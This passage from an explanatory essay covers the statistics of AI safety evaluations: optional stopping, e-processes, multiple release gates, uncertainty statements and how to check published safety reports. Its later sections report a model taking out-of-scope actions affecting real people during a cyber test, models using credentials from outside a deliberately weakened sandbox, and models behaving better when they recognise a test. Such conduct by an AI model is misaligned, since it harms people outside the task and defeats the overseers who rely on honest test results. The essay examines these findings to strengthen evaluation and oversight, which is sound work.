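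Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they did not measure how much Meta gained. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap, and picking the higher score is therefore misleading. Messing estimates that, with the number of votes a model typically has at launch, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 10 points from noise alone. Most of the team behind the audit worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the audit's main remedies, publishing every score and capping the number of private variants, would also suit safety gates.

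At a capability gate, reporting the highest score is usually right, because testers should be looking for the strongest setup. Noise then makes the score slightly too high, which can cause a false alarm but not a false pass. Reporting the lowest score or the first one would be suspicious.

### Several gates at once

Suppose a system must clear ten gates to be released, and each gate's test has at most a 5% chance of passing a system that breaches the limit. A system that breaches one limit must pass the test for that limit to be released, so its chance of release is at most 5%. The other nine tests can only lower that chance, so no correction for the number of tests is necessary.

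False alarms accumulate across tests. If a system is within all ten limits and each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests that use the same grader tend to produce false alarms together, which lowers the figure somewhat.

Loosening each gate to compensate would let more bad systems through. More data avoids this. To keep the total false-alarm chance at 5%, each of the ten tests may wrongly fail a good system only 0.5% of the time. Under the 95% rule, each test then needs about 1.6 times as many items as it would if it were the only gate.

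A correction for multiple testing is necessary when any one of several results is enough to support the conclusion. Examples are a policy that accepts a pass from any of three graders, or a regulator that checks 20 limits and fines the developer for any apparent breach. If each check had an independent 5% chance of showing a false breach, the regulator would fine a fully compliant developer about 64% of the time.

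*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes the usual account. It argues that an error rate belongs to the inference a researcher reports, so a claim about one test needs no adjustment for others. That is reasonable for a scientist who reports ten separate findings. But a release decision rests on the claim that "the system passed", and if any of five attempts could have produced that claim, its error rate is the combined rate for all five.

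### Stopping a test early

An ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only when it is checked once, on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. Because evaluations are expensive, a developer may instead check the interval as results arrive and stop once it clears the gate. The measured rate fluctuates around the true rate as data come in, so a developer who does this will often stop when the measured rate is favourable by chance. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) gives an example in which intervals with a nominal error rate of 10%, checked continuously, had an actual error rate of 70% after 500 observations. With unlimited data, a false rejection is typically certain, according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024).

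Valid sequential methods keep a running score that is hard to inflate by luck. One way to build such a score is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the harmful-answer rate is below 5%:

1. After each harmless answer, multiply the stake by 0.97/0.95, or 1.021.
2. After each harmful answer, multiply it by 0.03/0.05, or 0.6.
3. Pass the system if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.97/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.03/0.05) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. Someone who starts with 1 unit in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of a false pass is therefore at most 5%, however often the developer checks the results and whenever they stop testing. Statisticians call such a stake an e-process.

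The method can also require fewer prompts. A system with a true rate of 3% would need about 610 unrelated prompts on average, while a fixed-size test that passes such a system 95% of the time needs about 1,000. The invented assistant, with 15 harmful answers in 500, would have a stake of about 11.5, so testing would have to continue.

The prompts come in families of ten, so the developer should bet once per family. Multiplying the stake by 1.05 minus the family's share of harmful answers is also a fair bet if the true rate of harmful answers is 5%. The bet stays valid however closely the answers within a family are related, as long as the families are independent. Even with no harmful answers, it takes 62 families for the stake to reach 20, and the developer has fewer than that.

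The choice of method matters a lot at low rates. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses intervals that remain valid each time the results are checked, and stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the limit. Its margin after n answers is √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the permitted error. The formula is easy to apply but doesn't account for the lower variance of rare events. With δ at 5%, an assistant whose measured rate stayed at 3% would need about 7,900 answers to clear a 5% gate.

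*CELEUS* (2026) combines an e-process with a second model's predictions and picks the most informative items to grade. It needed 54% to 62% fewer graded items than rival methods to reach a given precision. However, its interval for the wider population includes an allowance for the size of the pool of items. With half of a 5% error budget assigned to it, that allowance is ±6.6 points for a pool of 500, wider than the invented gate.

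### The AI Security Institute's stopping tool

The UK's AI Security Institute released a free tool called optstop in August 2026. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains that optstop repeatedly fits a hierarchical Bayesian model during an evaluation. It ends the evaluation when the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when more data barely narrow it. Pilditch tried it in nine settings, each with about 200 items answered ten times. It would have cut the planned trials by 57% to 97% while changing the scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100.

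Those savings depend on the original test design. Ten answers per item is generous, and repeating an item adds little information about new items, so many of the trials were unnecessary anyway. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a post introducing the tool, acknowledges that leaner designs may save less.

Early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a few early failures can look like a precise estimate of zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, the tool stopped after 120 trials without this safeguard and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But that simulation applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%. The default threshold of 1% would not catch an early estimate of 2.7%, so testers who care about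 rare successes should probably raise the threshold.

The tool does not control false passes at a gate, because it stops when the interval is narrow enough, wherever the interval lies. With the default width of 5 points, a test of the invented assistant could end with an interval from 1.0% to 5.9%, which leaves the question open. Pilditch also notes that the tool guarantees the interval's width but not its coverage. In one simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

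For someone who believes the prior, a conformance probability of 95% means the same thing whenever the tester stops, because it depends only on the prior and the data. But this doesn't cap how often a particular system just over the limit will reach 95% at some point and pass. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) adds that the usual Bayesian defence of optional stopping can fail for the default priors that people use in practice. A developer can use optional stopping to save effort during development, but the test that decides a release needs a sample size fixed in advance or a method such as an e-process, which stays valid whenever testing stops.

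### How long a result lasts

A test result describes one version of a system under the test's conditions. Some later changes make the whole result unusable, and others only part of it.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Model, standing instructions, filters, tools, memory or limits | Run a full test; for a small edit, a comparison with the last fully tested version may be enough |
| Grader or its instructions | Recalibrate, then regrade the saved answers |
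| Test prompts leaked, or used to repair the system | Write new prompts and run a full test |
| Different mix of users | Reweight the old results; test any new kind of use |
| Wording of the gate | Apply the new rule to the old data, unless the measurand has changed |

For small edits, the developer needs an upper bound on the increase in the harmful-answer rate, not just a finding of no significant difference. The developer should also compare each update with the last fully tested version, because ten updates that each add 0.3 points would together add 3 points.

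*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, October 2026) proposes building these conditions into the result itself. It defines conformance as a failure rate below a limit, for a declared mix of uses, at a stated confidence and until a stated expiry. The claim covers one exact configuration and ends if the model version, prompts, tools, memory or resource limits change. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and deVadoss points out that the Act doesn't state the confidence at which a system's conformity must hold.

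The strict rule prevents arguments about which changes are substantial. But a developer that edits its standing instructions every week would need 52 tests a year, and each test would add another chance of a false pass. deVadoss simulated this problem with 24 successive tests of 400 trials each and a 5% limit on the failure rate. On average, 70% of the versions had a failure rate of 2% and the rest had a rate of exactly 5%.

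| Allowed false-pass chance | Sequences with at least one false pass | Acceptable versions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every test | 23% | 94% |
| Halved for each new test | 1% | 21% |
| Spent on each test, partly earned back with each pass | 34% | 92% |

Halving keeps the total below 5% for any number of tests, since 2.5% + 1.25% + … never exceeds 5%. But it eventually becomes too strict for a test of 400 trials, and almost nothing passed after the fifteenth test. α-investing, the method in the last row, aims instead to keep false passes to a small share of all passes. That may satisfy a regulator overseeing many low-stakes products, but it is a poor fit for a gate where a single false pass could be catastrophic.

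Halving seems more workable if later tests use more items. Under a normal approximation, the tenth test would need nearly three times as many items as an ordinary 5% test to give a good system the same chance of passing. A developer could also group its edits into a few larger updates and test those.

deVadoss proposes monitoring real failures between tests and switching to a fallback, such as human staff, when an alarm goes off. In his simulations, the alarm went off after an average of 55 tasks when the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%. When the rate rose to 8%, the alarm went off within 1,000 tasks in only 45% of runs. All of this evidence is synthetic and assumes that someone can label real failures correctly. Because monitoring can miss a moderate deterioration for that long, a test result needs an expiry date even if no alarm has gone off.

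## Writing the uncertainty statement and checking published ones

Once the developer of the invented chat assistant has a result, an uncertainty budget and a verdict, it has to report them in enough detail for people who weren't involved in the test to redo the decision. About 150 words are enough, as the middle column of the table shows. The last column splits up a poor statement of the same result: "In our tests, 97% of the assistant's answers were safe, comfortably above our 95% requirement." The dates and figures are invented.

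| Part | Full statement (invented) | Poor statement (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Probability that the first answer to a single message gives real help with causing harm, as trained reviewers would judge it under the written policy | "Safe" |
| System | Release version, filter on, default settings | "The assistant" |
| Test | 500 prompts in 50 families of ten, one answer each; 15 flagged | Nothing |
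| Estimate | 2.2% after correction for grader errors; u = 1.6 points | "97%" |
| 95% interval | 0.2% to 5.8%, by Monte Carlo | Nothing |
| Budget, in points | Sampling 1.31, mix of use 0.65, grader specificity 0.63, environment 0.32, grader sensitivity 0.08 | Nothing |
| Grader calibration | Flagged 90 of 100 harmful answers and 3 of 300 harmless ones | Nothing |
| Not tested | Long conversations, determined attackers, effect of recognising a test | Nothing |
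| Decision rule | Limit 5%. Pass at a conformance probability of 95% or more, fail at 90% or less, otherwise have reviewers read every flagged answer. Fixed 2 November 2026 | "95% requirement" |
| Verdict | Undecided, at 94% | "Comfortably above" |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027, or any change to the system | Nothing |

The numbers in the poor statement are correct, since the grader left 485 of the 500 answers (97%) unflagged. But a reader would conclude that the assistant had passed, even though the developer's rule calls for another check.

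The reader also can't find this out. The 97% could come from 100 prompts or from 50,000. Three harmful answers in 100 unrelated prompts give a Wilson interval of 1.0% to 8.5%, while 1,500 in 50,000 give 2.9% to 3.2%. The reader also can't allow for related prompts without the families, or correct for the grader without the calibration. A grader that caught only half of the harmful answers and never flagged a harmless one would also flag 3%, but the true rate would be 6%, which is over the limit.

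"95% requirement" is ambiguous too, because some readers will take it for a confidence level. It also has no date, so readers can't tell whether the developer chose the rule before or after seeing the result. The timing matters because several defensible calculations led to different verdicts on the assistant.

Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" instead of a probability, since "probability" invites people to generalise too far. The full statement needs both an observed frequency (15 flags in 500 answers) and an estimate of a probability (2.2%). The budget is meant to justify inferring the second from the first.

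For a headline or press release, the essentials fit in one line: "Harmful-answer rate 2.2% (95% interval 0.2% to 5.8%; 500 prompts in 50 families) against a limit of 5%: undecided." A statement for a capability gate also needs to list the tools, the time limit, the number of attempts and the score at each level of elicitation effort.

### The uncertainty certificate

Sokolov and colleagues, whose formula gave the effect of ignoring correlations, also propose a fixed format for such statements, called an uncertainty certificate. This is a signed, dated, machine-readable record that accompanies a score, like the calibration certificate for a laboratory instrument. It identifies the model, software version, dataset and test sample. It also gives the estimate for each component, the covariance between components, the combined score, its interval, and the settings needed to recalculate it, including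 the random seed. The certificate states the date by which the owner must recalibrate, and its signature reveals any later tampering.

Their worked example is a certificate for the simulated agent with two checks. It records the agent's score of 0.808, the interval of 0.768 to 0.847 and a recalibration date 90 days after issue. If a user's threshold is 0.75, the whole interval lies above it and the action can go ahead. If the threshold is 0.80, it falls inside the interval, so the decision goes to review instead of being made automatically. Assuming a normal distribution, the conformance probability is 99.8% for the 0.75 threshold and 65% for the 0.80 threshold.

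The invented assistant would also go to review, because its interval of 0.2% to 5.8% contains the 5% limit. The developer's three-way rule gives the same result, but the certificate is stricter because it requires the whole interval to lie below the limit. A result with a conformance probability of 96% would pass under the developer's rule but go to review under the certificate.

The certificate has no built-in threshold, so a cautious hospital and a games company could use the same record with different limits. The certificate also includes the interval calculated by assuming independence, so readers can see at which thresholds that shortcut would change the decision.

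However, the fields that Sokolov and colleagues list include neither a grader's error rates nor the untested conditions. This is understandable because their components are statistical measures that need no grader, but a certificate for a chat assistant would need to include both. A signature also proves only that the figures have not changed since they were signed, not that the test was good.

### Reporting advice and reporting practice

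Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) draws on the company's own experience to recommend how to design, run and report safety tests. It acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", the company means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. The claim can therefore be no stronger than those evaluations, and readers need the details in the full statement to judge it.

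Anthropic's definition of a safety evaluation covers a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. The invented assistant's statement leaves out severity, so a vague hint and a working recipe count equally if both give real help. The developer could add a row with the number of confirmed answers at each level of severity, but it would have to explain the levels, which is uncommon. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for them.

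Anthropic gives more specific advice in guidance linked to its wellbeing research grants. It asks researchers to calibrate graders against human experts' labels and report the agreement, and suggests grading with a different language model from the ones under test. It also asks them to inspect some transcripts by hand and be explicit about how simulated users may differ from real ones. The template covers most of this, but it uses separate counts for harmful and harmless answers instead of a single agreement figure.

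*Building strong safety evaluations* distinguishes propensity from specific capabilities, so dangerous-capability tests need their own reporting rules. An existing standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which comes with a three-page template, is meant to let outsiders tell whether a report has enough detail to assess a test's rigour. Three pages may suit such a test better than 150 words, because the link between a score and a real weapon needs explaining. The short statement could be the first page.

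Published benchmarks often don't follow this advice. Besides the missing intervals, Yu and colleagues found in their 2026 review that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) specify which risks they leave out. General disclaimers about uncertainty are much more common than entries like the template's "not tested" row. The review covers benchmarks, which are mostly research products, so its percentages don't apply to the safety reports companies publish with new models.

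Those reports can include the test row but omit the decision rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a biology exercise from the models' system card in which 13 of 16 participants on one task said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. Because Anthropic gives the counts, a reader can calculate a Wilson interval of 57% to 93%. The interval should be wider, since participants worked in teams and may have influenced one another. But Mowshowitz could not tell what higher number would have triggered the next biology threshold.

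Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives a count. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The rate is 21%, with an interval of 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. From the two whole numbers, a reader can tell that the problem was not a fluke and that its exact frequency is quite uncertain. The interval applies only to repeats of that challenge with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

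### A procedure for readers

Batalis learned to read scientific papers by asking what the researchers measured and what claims those measurements support. Those two questions are also a good place to start with a safety report, and the reader can then do a few calculations.

1. Write down the claim and the measurement separately, and note where they differ.
2. Find the number of items, the number of attempts at each and the number of bad results. If the report gives only percentages, work out the smallest numbers that could have produced them.
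3. Check whether items come in families or repeat one another, and reduce the effective sample size if they do.
4. Calculate an interval for each rate. To compare two rates from separate samples, calculate the standard uncertainty of the difference, √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). Chance could easily explain a difference smaller than about twice this figure.
5. Look for errors that more items would not reduce, such as grader bias, a changed test environment or a model that recognises the test.
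6. If the report declares a pass, find the rule and its date.

Any arithmetic that the report shows is also worth redoing. Yu and colleagues estimate users' exposure to harm by multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For violence and extremism, a refusal rate of 80.6% and a prevalence of 0.79% give 0.15%, but their table has 1.15%. For sexual content, the inputs give 0.90%, but the table has 0.12%. The two results may be in each other's rows, although the values don't match exactly. The formula is still sensible, but anyone who relied on the printed figures would be most concerned about the wrong category.

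### Checking the sandbox results for Mythos 5.2

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test in a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to confine an AI agent) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

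The word "escapes" in the headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, differs slightly from what the test measured. Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the test shows how often a model takes an opportunity to go outside it, not how often the model could break out of a sound one.

The three percentages are given without the number of scenarios tested. That number may be in section 6.5.1 of the system card, which Mowshowitz lists as the section on sandbox escapes. The percentages alone still put a lower limit on the number of attempts. The smallest test that would give 3.1% is one incident in 32 attempts, compared with one in 30 for 3.3% and seven in 18 for 39%. If all three models made the same number of attempts, each made at least 359, because with fewer attempts no two whole numbers of incidents would round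 to 3.1% and 3.3%. Those could be 359 different scenarios, or a few dozen scenarios with several attempts at each.

The table shows how much the differences could vary by chance for several possible test sizes, if the attempts were independent.

| Attempts per model (hypothetical) | Opus 5.5 minus Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5 minus Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.2 ± 2.6 points | 35.9 ± 5.3 points |
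| 1,000 | 0.2 ± 1.5 points | 35.9 ± 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 ± 0.5 points | 35.9 ± 1.0 points |
| 60,000 | 0.2 ± 0.2 points | 35.9 ± 0.4 points |

The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be noise. With 360 attempts each, the difference is one incident (11 against 12), and distinguishing the two rates would take about 60,000 attempts per model. Comparing the models scenario by scenario could lower that number. In the best case, Opus 5.5 had an incident in every scenario where Mythos 5.2 did, plus a few more. Even then, a conventional test would need at least six extra incidents to detect a difference, which would take about 3,000 scenarios. Unless the test was that large, the fair summary is that the two models performed about equally.

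Sampling noise does not explain the gap to Mythos 5, whatever the number of scenarios. The smallest possible tests would have one incident in 32 attempts against seven in 18. Randomly assigning those eight incidents among the 50 attempts would produce a gap at least this large only about once in 500 tries. With 360 attempts per model, chance would be a reasonable explanation only if related scenarios produced a design effect of at least about 45.

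Without the sample size, readers can't judge how precise the 3.1% is. One incident in 32 gives an interval of 0.6% to 16%, and 11 in 360 give 1.7% to 5.4%. A customer who wanted a rate below 5% couldn't be confident of it from either result, but could be from 310 incidents in 10,000.

A real difference between test results may still have several causes. If Mythos 5.2 recognised the test more often than Mythos 5 did, some of the improvement could be due to the model behaving better when it knew it was being tested. According to cheema, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5 transcripts in Anthropic's audits. If the same shares applied in the sandbox test, and neither model ever went outside the sandbox when this awareness affected it, the rates of doing so in the remaining runs would be 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 5.2% for Opus 5.5. This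 would reverse the two models' order but leave both far below 39%.

Those shares come from a different test, however. In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, an early version considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases. As an extreme case, suppose awareness suppressed the behaviour in the same share of the sandbox runs. A measured rate of 3.1% would then be compatible with a rate of 78% in the other runs. Readers therefore need figures on awareness from the sandbox test itself before they can say how much safer Mythos 5.2 is in real use.

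The same release includes a comparison that is much easier to check because it gives the sample size. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. If each model had one attempt at each vulnerability, the difference of 8.3 points has a standard uncertainty of about 1.2 points. Vulnerabilities in the same program are probably related, but the design effect would have to exceed 13 for chance to explain the gap.

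### The cost of fuller reporting

Developers may object that they don't have time for all this. AISI notes that some frontier evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens and that rapid release cycles leave less time to run them.

Most of that expense is for testing, though, and most rows of the template contain information the developer already has. Publishing the number of prompts, the families, the count of flagged answers and the date of the rule takes no extra work. Computing clustered standard errors takes a few lines of code. Collecting the 400 human labels for the grader takes real work, but a developer who skips them can't interpret its own result or explain it to others.

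If the expense of testing is the obstacle, more efficient methods can free some of the budget. One is the stopping tool that Pilditch describes. Another is adaptive testing, which chooses each item based on the earlier answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items were enough to recover the scores on several individual safety benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost.

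That saving suits routine monitoring better than release decisions. The method can predict a full score from ten items because it relies on patterns in the answers of 192 earlier models, and a new system may not follow them. Without those patterns, a system that gives harmless answers to ten unrelated prompts could still plausibly have a harmful-answer rate as high as 26%. A developer could use short adaptive tests during development and use the resources saved to add new scenario families to the test that decides the release.

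Cutting repeats of the same item is usually a safer way to save money than shortening each attempt. AISI has found that evaluations with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer agents. At a capability gate, this underestimation makes a false pass more likely.

How much to report can also depend on what is at stake. If a result is ten standard uncertainties from the gate, the one-line version and a link to the data are probably enough. The full budget matters when a reasonable change in one row could change the verdict, as it could for the invented assistant.

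### Sensitive details

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Few parts of the template create this problem. A sample size or an interval doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and the template doesn't include the prompts. The risky rows are "not tested" and "grader calibration". Attackers could learn from the first that nobody has examined long conversations, and from the second which attacks the grader tends to miss.

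The best response to a known gap in testing is to test the missing use or block it before release. If neither is possible, the developer can publish the gap's size without its location, for example by saying that about 10% of expected use went untested. It can also publish the grader's overall error rates and keep the breakdown by type of attack private. The total uncertainty should still include the uncertainty from anything kept private, or the public interval will be too narrow.

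Someone outside the company should see the rest. Anthropic has started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's criteria for such evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate. An evaluator with this access could confirm the counts, recalculate the interval and check that the rule predates the test, without disclosing any prompts. A developer without an outside evaluator could at least publish a digital fingerprint of the full statement on the day of the decision. A regulator who later asks for the document could then use the fingerprint to check whether it has been changed.

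Developers should explain their redactions, as Anthropic does in its August 2026 risk report with a section on their scope. They would help readers most by also stating whether the hidden material brings the result closer to the limit. METR's preferred wording for the result at Anthropic's R&D gate, "roughly two", would have shown this without revealing any figures on computing power.
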